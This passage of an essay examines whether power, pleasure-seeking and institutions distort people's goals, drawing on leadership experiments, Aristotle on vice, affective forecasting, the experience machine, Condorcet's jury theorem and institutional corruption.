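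Suppose she gains 5 from each unit and breaking the norm causes her a discomfort of 6. She will stop at the norm. If power reduces the discomfort to 4, she will exceed the norm, although *n* has not changed and she still knows where the limit is. In this model, power changes her conduct but not her judgement about what a responsible leader should do. The researchers go further and conclude that leaders "changed their moral perspectives", but they took their poll before anyone had power, so it cannot show whether the leaders' opinions changed afterwards.

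### Feeling powerful

Psychologists have studied power's effect on judgement more directly, often by asking people to imagine having power or remember having it. In the studies that Bendahan and colleagues review, powerful people tended to ignore advice, be overconfident and be worse at seeing another person's point of view. If years in charge have affected the official this way, she might sincerely underrate the clinic because she no longer pictures the families who would use it. Power would then have distorted her judgement about what the town's money is for.

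This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bendahan and colleagues note that imagining power may differ from having it, that participants can often guess how the experimenter expects a powerful person to behave, and that little usually depends on their answers. They nevertheless infer that the effects are strong, since people behaved selfishly even with so little to gain. But that inference depends on the results being reliable, and little more than half of the findings retested in the large replication project of 2026 held up. A study in which students wrote about feeling powerful should be given no better odds of holding up until somebody has repeated it successfully.

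Mead (2018) suggests that power might alter judgement by making people more narcissistic and, in particular, making them feel more entitled. Someone who feels entitled can take more than her share without ignoring her view of what is fair, because she now thinks her fair share is larger. If so, some of what looks like greed is distorted judgement. Researchers could test this in the leadership game by repeating the question about responsible leaders after the leaders had held power for a while.

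### Change, selection and opportunity

Leaders in the Swiss experiments were chosen at random, so those with more power cannot have behaved worse merely because worse people had sought it. Outside the laboratory, selection might still explain much of the corruption in high office. Random choice also doesn't settle whether power changed the leaders or only let them do what they were already willing to do. About half the leaders whose power never increased also took the selfish option at least once in the last two stages, after saying that a responsible leader would not.

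Bendahan and colleagues measured leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire several weeks before their experiment. Leaders who scored higher made fewer selfish decisions at first, but their scores made no detectable difference to how they responded to gaining power. This counts somewhat against the idea that power merely reveals who is dishonest, because if it did, we would expect honest people to withstand it. However, people who describe themselves as honest on a questionnaire may not know how they would behave in charge of other people's money.

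Power's estimated effect on the growth of selfish decisions was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone, though it was present in both groups. Bendahan and colleagues also describe earlier work by DeCelles and others, in which people who cared less about being moral were more likely to act selfishly when they gained power. On this evidence, Acton's dictum is too simple, because power's effect depends partly on what people were like before they had it.

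The researchers suggest an experiment that would better show whether power changes a leader's judgement or only gives her more opportunity. A leader would have the same options for paying one follower throughout, but would later gain power over other people elsewhere. If she then treated the first follower worse, neither a larger temptation nor harm being spread more thinly could explain it. Taking the extra power away again would also help, because a leader who had only been using an opportunity should return to her old behaviour at once, while one whose judgement had changed might go on thinking she deserved more.

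### Losing sight of the end

In book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts weakness of will with vice, in which a person's judgement has changed more thoroughly. A weak-willed man still has the right aim and regrets acting against it. A self-indulgent man pursues excessive pleasures by choice and has no regrets, because he stands by his choice. Aristotle compares weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes in fits, and vice to a chronic illness such as consumption.

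Aristotle thinks the weak-willed man is easier to cure than the vicious man. Ends are the starting points of reasoning about action, as first assumptions are in mathematics, and he holds that virtue preserves them while vice destroys them. Once a man no longer accepts a starting point, nobody can argue him back to it by reasoning from it. Aristotle says that people get these starting points from virtue, whether natural or acquired by habit, rather than from argument.

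Scholars disagree about what replaces the right end once vice has destroyed it. On one reading, the vicious person has bad principles and lives by them as steadily as a good person lives by good ones. Julia Annas describes Aristotle's bad man as someone who believes in what he is doing. Book VII seems to support her, but in book IX Aristotle says that bad people are at odds with themselves, want one thing while wishing for another, and are full of regret, which sounds more like the weak-willed man. Some scholars have concluded that Aristotle contradicts himself. Others interpret book IX to fit the principled reading, and Thomas Brickhouse suggests that the two books describe successive stages. On his account, a person begins with a policy of pursuing pleasure, and his desires eventually wreck it.

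Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Vice*, argues that Aristotle's vicious person was conflicted all along. Part of his case depends on the position of the word "always" in a sentence of book VII. Aristotle may mean that the self-indulgent man holds, as a policy, that he should always pursue the pleasure at hand, or that whenever a pleasure is at hand, he thinks he should pursue it. Müller prefers the second translation, partly because of the Greek word order and partly because nobody who had thought about it would adopt such a foolish policy. Even a convinced hedonist, who believes that only pleasure is good in itself, can see that some pleasures prevent greater pleasure later.

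One example is a coward who throws away his shield and runs from battle. While he is afraid, he thinks safety matters most, but on another day he drinks heavily or commits adultery without thinking about safety. On Müller's reading, the coward can still use reason to plan and decide, but he has no settled view of a good life to guide it, and his idea of the good follows his feelings. The weak-willed man differs because his reason still pushes him towards the right thing even while he does the wrong one.

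This reading explains book IX well, but it must be reconciled with the statement in book VII that the self-indulgent man has no regrets. One way is to distinguish regretting the consequences of a choice from regretting the end it served. The coward may be sorry about the disgrace, and the drinker about his headache, without either thinking he had the wrong end.

The official could go wrong in either way. Suppose years of taking bribes, or of being applauded for opening handsome buildings, have changed her view of what a town is for. If she is principled, she now believes a town exists to be admired, and she votes for squares every year with a clear conscience. If she is conflicted, she votes for the square after lunch with the architects and for the clinic when she fears losing her seat. She regrets each decision when the bills arrive, but never considers what purpose the spending should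 serve.

Neither portrait rests on experiments, and an afternoon in a laboratory is too short to produce a corrupt character. Aristotle says that people do not notice their own vice, though they do notice their own weakness of will. The experiments avoid this difficulty by using outside raters and a poll taken beforehand. The official who takes a bribe against her better judgement can compare what she did with what she thinks she should have done. The principled official finds no such difference, because she has acted on what she believes. The conflicted official may notice that she is unhappy, but her view of the good changes too often for her to see that this is the cause, so she is likely to blame the architects.

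A good official and a thoroughly corrupt one may both have a clear conscience, so it is poor evidence of sound ends and no evidence of corruption. Anyone can accuse an opponent of a vice that she would be unable to detect in herself, and her sincere denial cannot settle the matter. Someone else has to judge her ends by a defensible standard.

Nathan could still appeal to David's own standard. If David had lost that standard too, the story of the stolen lamb would not have made him angry.

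## Pleasure as a guide to what to want

Aristotle's self-indulgent man could go wrong in two ways. He might misjudge what will please him, and open a third bottle that he hardly enjoys. Or he might enjoy every glass and still be wrong to arrange his life around drinking. Researchers can test for the first mistake by comparing what people pursue, or expect to enjoy, with what they do enjoy. Whether pleasure should be the goal of a life is a matter for argument, although philosophers have recently drawn on surveys too.

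### Pursuing pleasure and believing in it

Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. It is a version of psychological egoism, so Butler's reply to the egoist applies to it too. Hedonism as a theory of value holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Hedonic pursuit is choosing something for the sake of pleasure or relief, whatever one believes about value.

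Believing that pleasure is good is different from pursuing one's own pleasure. A monk who thinks pleasure worthless may still sneak food at night, and because hedonism counts other people's pain as bad too, a hedonist may give up her holiday to nurse a stranger. Even if psychological hedonism were true, it would describe what people want without showing that they are right to want it.

### Wanting and liking

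People tend to assume that anyone who keeps going back for something must enjoy it. Similarly, the dominant theory among neuroscientists in the 1980s was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed this too, until experiments on taste began to change their minds.

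Those experiments needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how eagerly an animal sought its food. The amount a rat eats depends on whether it approaches the food and chooses to swallow it, so researchers put the taste straight into its mouth and record its facial expressions. Sweet and bitter tastes produce different expressions, and *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* notes that rodents, human infants and other primates share many of them.

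According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, damaging the dopamine system with a toxin, or blocking dopamine with drugs, changes how much animals eat but may leave their reactions to taste unchanged. Such an animal may ignore a bowl of sugar water but still show the usual signs of pleasure when someone puts the sugar water in its mouth. Berridge says the animal has lost "wanting" but kept "liking". Wanting in his sense is a pull towards a reward, and it does not require a belief that the reward is worth having.

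The distinction between wanting and pleasure helps explain addiction. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine produces wanting, addicts should crave the drug more without enjoying it more, which describes addiction better than the alternative. If dopamine produced pleasure, they would enjoy the drug more and could get by on less of it, which nobody thinks happens.

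Liking seems to depend on much less of the brain than wanting does. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge traces liking to a network of small "hedonic hotspots" that is easily disrupted, whereas the dopamine system is large and robust. He suggests this may be one reason people have intense desires more often than intense pleasures.

Much of this evidence concerns sweet tastes in rats, and a rat's expression is not a report of how it feels. Choosing a career also involves more than responding to sugar. But the experiments do weaken the inference from "I keep wanting this" to "I must enjoy it". The official who always finds time for another site visit to the riverside square may enjoy the visits less than she thinks.

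### Predicting feelings

People can also ask themselves how something will feel. Psychologists call the answer an affective forecast. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert made errors in these forecasts famous, and coined the term "impact bias" for people's tendency to overestimate how strong and lasting their feelings will be. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites studies in which people overestimated how nervous they would be when running a race, and how bad they would feel if their candidate lost a presidential election.

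Errors in predicting feelings can be modest. In one experiment in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people made offers that others could accept or reject. They knew which outcome would please them but overestimated how strongly they would feel. On average, they predicted a score of 6.94 for their good feelings if an offer was accepted, and reported 6.34 when it was. For their bad feelings about a rejection, they predicted 6.01 and reported 5.52.

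In 2012 Linda Levine and her colleagues argued that the questionnaires had produced much of the bias. Suppose a researcher asks a voter in October how happy she will be in general if her candidate loses. Because the question mentions the election, she may instead describe how she will feel about the defeat. In November, after the defeat, the researcher asks how happy she is in general, and she thinks of her children and her dinner as well. Her two answers differ, even if she correctly predicted her feelings about the defeat.

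Wilson and Gilbert defended the impact bias, and *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes it as debated. Some studies report accurate forecasts, and others find that people underestimate their feelings. Levine's criticism may show that people's forecasts are more accurate than they seemed, but not that they are much better guides to choice. If the voter wants to know how a defeat would affect her life, she needs to predict her general mood. Correctly predicting how she will feel whenever she thinks of the defeat won't help if she forgets how rarely she will think of it.

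An inaccurate forecast can still lead to the right choice. A man might predict happiness scores of 9, 7 and 5 for three jobs that would give him 7, 5 and 3. Each forecast is two points too high, but he still picks the right job. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* distinguishes absolute accuracy, which researchers measure by subtracting the actual feeling from the forecast, from relative accuracy, which they measure by correlating the two. The man's forecasts have perfect relative accuracy despite their poor absolute accuracy. However, even a strong correlation across many people who each report on a single event would not show how well any of them ranks their own options.

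More encouragingly, *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that when people made decisions such as which college to apply to or how to rank medical residency programmes, they said they relied more on how intensely they expected to feel than on how often or for how long. They also predicted intensity most accurately. Medical students who predicted intensity well were more satisfied with their programmes months later, though other differences between the students might explain that.

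A hedonist should be less encouraged, because she has to add up pleasure over time. Two weeks of delight in a new kitchen add less to a life than twenty years of enjoying a garden most evenings. She therefore needs to predict how often and for how long she will enjoy each, which people do less well.

### More screen time than people planned

Someone can also predict a pleasure correctly, decide against it and have it anyway. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much social media use comes from such failures of self-control in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. They used "social media" rather broadly, to cover Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

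Some participants, chosen at random, could set daily time limits for their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit immediately. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who were content with their screen time would have had little reason to restrict it.

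The economists also offered some participants, chosen in a separate random draw, $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less a day than the other participants for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three. Using the apps less had apparently weakened the habit.

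Allcott and colleagues then combined the two results in a model. A lapse of self-control today raises use tomorrow by strengthening the habit, so the long-run effect of lapses is larger than the 22 minutes that the limits removed. They estimated that without self-control problems people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, a fall of 31%. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief published by the Brookings Institution, still attributes about one-third of use to self-control problems.

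The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade. The participants were volunteers studied early in the coronavirus pandemic, although weighting them to resemble the American population made the estimate larger. The surveys guided people through setting their limits, and the economists suspect that merely offering limits would have had less effect. The estimate also leaves out the effects users have on one another, which may be why some people use a platform they wish did not exist.

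In this study, a self-control problem means using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. Like Sam with his wine, most participants had a fair idea of what they were doing. Those without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 4%. The advance choice may not be the better one, because people can also plan badly, for instance out of guilt about a harmless pastime.

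The experiment also did not show that scrolling was less pleasant than what people did instead. Participants who received the payments reported better concentration, but any changes in their happiness, life satisfaction and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. Someone might set a limit because she expects to be happier without the phone, or because she wants to finish writing her novel and would want that even if the phone were more fun.

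### The experience machine

If she would want to finish the novel even if doing so meant less pleasure overall, she seems to have an end besides pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that such ends are good for people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give its users any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains.

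The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers Nozick's 1989 version of the thought experiment. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and everyone else can use one too, so nobody has to stay out to look after other people. The user enters for life and forgets entering, so knowing that her triumphs are artificial can't spoil them.

Nozick's target is hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure makes a life go better for the person living it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

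1. A life in the machine would contain more pleasure than the life a person would otherwise lead.
2. If hedonism about well-being is true, the life in the machine would therefore be better for her.
3. Most people who consider only their own good would nevertheless choose reality.
4. The best explanation is that something besides pleasure, such as living in contact with reality, is good for people in itself.
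5. Hedonism about well-being is therefore probably false.

Nozick stipulates that life in the experience machine is more pleasant than real life, so a hedonist has to accept that plugging in is the better choice. Critics have concentrated on why people refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the fact that most people value reality doesn't show that they are right to, and the same is true of wealth. The argument against hedonism therefore depends on there being no better explanation of their refusal than that reality is valuable in itself.

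Most people refuse to enter the machine. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 84% chose reality. However, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the case rules out, such as fear that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to their families, which are a good reason to stay but have no bearing on what would be best for them. Philosophers do not seem to be better at accepting the terms of the case. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the case wrongly, compared with 39% of other people.

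These mistakes do not explain most of the refusals. Excluding the third who worried about breakdowns and similar problems, about three-quarters of the remaining students still chose reality. Some who accepted the machine may also have misunderstood the case.

### Waking up in the machine

Status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are, might better explain why people refuse Nozick's experience machine. Everyone who considers his offer believes that she already lives in reality, so refusing it also means keeping her present life. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard separated choosing reality from keeping one's present life by reversing the case. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man apologises for a mix-up that has left you in an experience machine all your life, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

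De Brigard gave different groups of students different descriptions of the real life that awaited them outside the machine. 87% preferred to stay in the machine when that life was in a maximum-security prison, 50% when it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, and 59% when the description stressed only that it was nothing like the life they knew. If contact with reality were what people cared about most, more of them should have wanted to leave. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, adds that aversion to risk may also affect these choices.

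The reversed cases weaken Nozick's argument less than some accounts suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share choosing reality dropped to 13%, but that figure comes from the 24 students who faced prison, and a person can value reality without wanting to live in a prison cell. De Brigard also didn't put Nozick's original case to any of his groups. Staying for the sake of one's friends isn't clearly irrational either, since unplugging may mean losing everyone one knows. Basil Smith's experiments suggest that this difference from Nozick's case may exaggerate the bias.

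Weijers tried to remove people's preference for the familiar altogether. His students advised a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences had happened in the machine. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5% of the students chose the machine. Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the theory that only a person's experiences matter to her well-being.

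Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replied that someone can value reality and still advise Boris to enter the experience machine, if they think so much extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. In Rowland's version, Boris is therefore equally happy either way. A hedonist should then be indifferent between the two lives, but 73 of 81 participants chose reality for Boris.

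| Case | Chose reality | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer (Weijers's test) | 84% | 16% |
| Already in the machine, with prison outside (De Brigard) | 13% | 87% |
| Already in the machine, with an unfamiliar life outside (De Brigard) | 41% | 59% |
| Already in the machine, with riches in Monaco outside (De Brigard) | 50% | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine (Weijers) | 45.5% | 54.5% |
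| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 90% | 10% |

One of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's two objections to Rowland's study is that he did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But he did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who thought the lives equally good should also have divided about evenly between the two answers.

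The other objection is that Boris loses nothing by living in reality in this version, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose reality in case it matters. That is a fair point about what a careful hedonist would do. But most of Rowland's participants said that reality matters in itself, and people who were almost sure that only pleasure matters would be unlikely to say that.

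These results most naturally suggest that many people value reality but would give it up for enough pleasure. In another study that supports this reading, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives its user pleasure without cutting her off from the world, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Some of the rise may have come from people finding pills less alarming than tanks and electrodes.

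Hedonism about well-being denies that reality has any value of its own, so it is false if people are right to value reality for itself even slightly. Matthew Silverstein argues that people value reality only because pleasure has shaped all their desires. On his account, real friends and real achievements have usually brought them pleasure, so they have come to want such things even when the pleasure is missing. This defence relies on a form of psychological hedonism, to which the experience machine looks like a counterexample. Others might explain the attachment to reality by evolution. On either explanation, a hedonist would still need to argue that the attachment's origin discredits it.

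### Mill's competent judges

Nobody who answers these surveys has lived in an experience machine, though Weijers asked his students to imagine that they had tried one. John Stuart Mill thought that people should leave such comparisons to those who know both sides. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he defended hedonism but held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He considered one pleasure more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation.

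Mill expected such judges to prefer the pleasures of the intellect and the imagination to those of the body. He thought that fools who disagree with Socrates do so because they "only know their own side of the question".

Aristotle made the good person the measure of what is worth wanting but didn't explain how to recognise such a person. Mill's judges of pleasure are easier to find because they qualify by experience. Someone who has enjoyed both poetry and darts can compare them without having to predict what either would be like.

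Even an experienced judge can want what she doesn't much like. A heavy user of social media who has spent evenings with her phone and evenings with a book may still reach for the phone. Mill said that people often choose the nearer pleasure out of weakness of character, while knowing that it is less valuable, and he did not count such choices as verdicts on which pleasure is better. On that view, a limit she set on her phone use the day before is better evidence of her preference than what she does that evening. But somebody must then decide which of her choices count, and a person who favours poetry will be tempted to blame weakness whenever a judge prefers darts.

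Mill also required judges to still be able to enjoy both kinds of pleasure. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies if neglected, and he thought many who chose lower pleasures had lost the ability to enjoy anything else. The same rule should disqualify a scholar who can no longer enjoy darts. A philosopher who tries a fool's pleasures once and is bored has not learned what the fool enjoys about them, yet Mill assumed that Socrates knew the fool's pleasures as well as his own.

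A more serious problem is that the judges' preferences may not be about pleasure. Suppose a novelist who has experienced both writing and lying on a beach says the beach is more pleasant but still prefers to write. If her preference settles which is better, something other than pleasantness makes writing better, and Mill seems to have given up hedonism. He could count only pleasantness, but then her judgement favours the beach even though she prefers to write.

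Mill could reply that pleasures of different kinds have no common scale, and that writing gives her a better pleasure, even if a less intense one. He would then need her to compare the two purely as pleasures, and her choice alone doesn't show that she has. She would have to answer separately what she prefers and what she would enjoy.

### Choosing against predicted happiness

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked a similar pair of questions. They described choices between two options to 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults representative of the United States and 633 Cornell University students. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000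 that allowed about six.

These people were predicting how they would feel and act in imaginary situations, so they were not Mill's judges. The comparison is still useful because each person's choice and prediction rest on the same beliefs about the options, so a bad forecast cannot by itself explain why the two differ.

Overall, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The exceptions mostly went in one direction. The table gives results for the Cornell students, leaving out those who expected no difference in happiness.

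| Options | Choice matched predicted happiness | Most common mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 95% | No clear pattern |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% chose income but expected sleep to make them happier |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 75% | 22% chose the selective college but expected the sociable one to make them happier |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% chose the practical career but expected the passion to make them happier |

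Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit as a check on their method, since little besides enjoyment is at stake in choosing it. The gaps were larger for the decisions that students considered important in their lives. The gaps were somewhat smaller, but still present, when different people answered the two questions, so asking the same people both questions may have encouraged some of them to give different answers.

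The researchers also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of life. Predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices. It alone accounted for 38% of the variation, and adding the other eleven raised this only to 41%. For the choice between a passion and a career, however, the other considerations raised the figure from 24% to 37%. Across all the choices, the considerations that added most were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status.

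Hedonists and pluralists can accept all these figures and disagree about what they mean. A student might take the practical career because it would give her more purpose, while predicting that it would make her less happy. To a hedonist, purpose is good for her only if it brings pleasure, and she has presumably allowed for that pleasure in her prediction. If nobody else gains by her choice, she has made a mistake. Christopher Hsee and his colleagues interpret similar gaps as mistakes, in which people give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to considerations that seem more rational. Pluralists think that several things are good in themselves, so to them the student may have made no mistake and simply given up some happiness for another good thing.

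When Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students about such mismatches, only 7% said theirs would have been mistakes, though 23% thought they might regret them. This fits the pluralist's view better, but it doesn't settle the question, because the official with the house by the river would also deny having made a mistake.

The researchers also asked many participants what they would want themselves to choose. In 28% of cases, the answer differed from what they said they would choose, so some mismatches may have been lapses of self-control, which a pluralist can regret as much as a hedonist. The other considerations still helped to explain choices after the researchers excluded that 28%.

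A pluralist does not have to defend every choice that departs from predicted happiness. In all seven situations that offered more money, people favoured the money more often in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. Aristotle would say that someone who gives up happiness for money she has no use for has mistaken a means for an end. But she may have a use for it, such as supporting her parents. A hedonist can approve of that choice too if it adds more to their happiness than it takes from hers, because their pleasure is as good as her own.

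Predicted happiness in these surveys also differs somewhat from what a hedonist means by pleasure. In Denver, people's choices matched their predictions most closely when the question was about satisfaction with life. The mismatch rate was 11% for that question, compared with 17% when the question was about how happy they would feel in a typical week. But people who say they would be satisfied with a life may already be counting purpose or achievement in its favour. The question about feelings is closer to what a hedonist means by pleasure, and by that measure she has to call more of the choices mistakes.

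In a small follow-up, the researchers asked Cornell students whether they would prefer a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that American women have gained since the 1970s. Some chose the world with those freedoms although they expected to be happier without them, and significantly fewer did the reverse. A pluralist can say that freedom was worth the loss of happiness. A hedonist could defend these students' choice by arguing that other people would be happier in that world, or that the students had predicted their own feelings badly. If neither was true, she would have to say that they had chosen the worse world.

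## How groups and institutions set distorted goals

The official who chose between the clinic and the riverside square decided alone, so one person's distorted judgement could settle the matter. If the town voted instead, residents' errors might cancel out, provided each erred in a different way. But residents who share an interest, or who grew up under the same bad institutions, may all err in the same direction, and a vote won't correct that.

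### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority judges better than its individual members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that he considered a choice between two options, like a jury's verdict. He assumed that each voter is right more than half the time (competence), and that one voter being right doesn't make another any more or less likely to be right (independence). If both assumptions hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

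Suppose three residents are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one of them. For an odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the general formula is:

chance that the majority is right = the sum, for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

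Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so the town would do far better to ask one resident picked at random.

Now suppose that each resident usually has a 60% chance of being right, but that in 30% of decisions a shared interest, such as owning houses near the river, lowers everyone's chance to 40%. A majority vote among 101 residents is then right about 69% of the time (0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 2%). Adding voters can never raise this above 70%, because it makes the majority almost certain to be right in the ordinary decisions but almost certain to be wrong in the others.

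| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Shared interest in 30% of decisions | Each right 54% of the time, independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 60% | 61% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 69% | 79% |
| 1,001 | over 99% | under 1% | 70% | over 99% |

Across all decisions, a resident with the shared interest is right 54% of the time, which is enough to meet Condorcet's condition of competence. But the residents' votes are not independent, as he also required. If one neighbour votes wrongly, the chance that the interest is at work in that decision rises from 30% to 39%, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. An observer who overlooked this would use the last column and trust a large town far too much.

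The votes are independent within each kind of decision, but in one kind the voters are no longer competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension, and they question the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. Discussion can sharpen this tension, because residents who meet to hear evidence, as in a citizens' assembly, may each judge better but also pick up one another's mistakes.

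Opposed interests do much less harm. If half the residents live by the river and are right 40% of the time, while the other half live near the site of the clinic and are right 80% of the time, a majority vote among 101 residents is right about 99% of the time. The second half need not be wiser, since their self-interest happens to favour the better choice.

The theorem also assumes there is a right answer for the voters to find. If the residents' desires determine what the town should aim at, a woman who votes for the square because she would enjoy it provides part of the evidence about those desires.

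### Self-interest in political opinion

In reviews published around 1990, the psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk concluded that self-interest usually has weak effects on Americans' political opinions. Party loyalty, ideology and racial attitudes predicted those opinions much better. The main exceptions were issues in which people had a large and obvious stake, such as property taxes for homeowners.

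A more recent study, *Self-interest and voter support for defund the police* (Roman and Newman, 2025), supports them. Residents of a county voted on a measure that targeted the sheriff's department. The department policed some of them, while others lived just outside its jurisdiction and would lose less if its budget fell. Roman and Newman compared neighbouring precincts on either side of the boundary and found little or no evidence that people had voted to protect their own police service. Hostility to minorities explained much more of the vote. So a vote can be distorted even without self-interest, and a widespread prejudice would stop the jury theorem from applying, just as a shared interest does.

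Jason Weeden and the psychologist Robert Kurzban think researchers have underestimated self-interest. Their ProSocial World essay *We like to think people vote against their self interest* tests the claim that unemployed people do not particularly favour policies that would help them. In a large American survey, roughly three-quarters of the unemployed thought the government should provide a decent standard of living for people out of work, compared with less than half of full-time workers. Over half of the unemployed wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with about a quarter of full-time workers.

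In *Self-Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, Weeden and Kurzban (2017) also object to how other researchers define self-interest. Most call it self-interest when an unemployed man supports unemployment benefits, although the policy also helps many strangers. They call it group interest when a member of a religious minority opposes discrimination against that minority, although he benefits himself. Weeden and Kurzban argue that such narrow definitions largely ruled out finding strong effects of self-interest. They also count long-term and non-economic advantages as self-interest, such as a young woman's interest in keeping abortion legal in case she ever needs one.

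The economist Bryan Caplan replies, in *Conspiracy Theory*, that Weeden and Kurzban ignore the size of the advantage. He imagines people who volunteer at a soup kitchen every week and get one free lunch at McDonald's a year. They gain something, but one lunch is not a sensible explanation for a year's work. He also points out that educated people may hold different opinions because they understand policies better, whereas Weeden and Kurzban treat education as a sign of where someone's interests lie.

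The dispute is partly statistical. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, Caplan says he would change his mind if self-interest still predicted opinions nearly as well after controlling for ideology, and ideology itself mattered little. Whether that is a fair test depends on where ideology comes from. Suppose a man moves to the left because he loses his job. Comparing him only with equally left-wing people who have jobs would hide the effect of his interests. But if he was already left-wing before he lost his job, ignoring ideology would exaggerate that effect.

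Experiments can avoid some of these difficulties. In *Carving Out*, Haselswerdt (2020) used proposals that exempt people of certain ages, so that they affect only some of a group of otherwise similar people. Someone who opposes cuts to a programme for the old out of sympathy for people like himself should still oppose them when he is exempt. *Carving Out* reports effects of self-interest among older Americans exempt from cuts to Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65.

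Sears and Funk are probably right that most people do not simply calculate what they would gain from a policy, but the effects of self-interest on opinions about issues such as unemployment benefits look too large to dismiss. These effects may not all be distortions. An unemployed man knows what it is like to live on the benefit. His employed neighbour may not, and she has her own interest in lower taxes, so the gap between their opinions doesn't show whose judgement is worse.

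### Institutional corruption

A town can pursue bad goals even when its residents judge well what it should aim for, if the institution that acts for them depends on the wrong people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguished individual from institutional corruption in *Ethics in Congress* (1995). A senator who takes money for herself in return for a favour is corrupt as an individual. Institutional corruption occurs when a senator gets something she needs to do her job, such as campaign contributions, in a way that damages the legislature's proper work.

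One of Thompson's cases concerns five United States senators who met banking regulators in 1987 to discuss a savings bank the regulators were investigating. Its owner, Charles Keating, had contributed large sums to the senators' campaigns and political causes. Senators have to raise money, and they may properly help people who have trouble with a government agency. But when donors get more help than others, the help no longer serves its purpose, even if no senator has agreed to help in exchange for money.

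In *Republic, Lost* (2011), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig describes corruption as a problem of dependence. He argues that Congress should depend on the people, but its members also depend on the small minority who fund their campaigns. This dependence can be entirely legal. Candidates whom donors dislike may run out of money before most voters have heard of them, and those who stay in the race learn to avoid subjects that might put donors off.

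The same could happen in the town with the riverside square. Suppose the officials in the planning department are honest and take no bribes, but the department gets half its income from fees that developers pay when it approves their projects. A clinic brings in no fees, so a department that recommends too many clinics will have to dismiss staff. The officials might still think the town needs a clinic while they work on squares. Or they might start to judge the town's success by the number of projects they approve, because that is what their meetings are about. Dismissing the official who favours squares would achieve little, since her successor would have the same budget.

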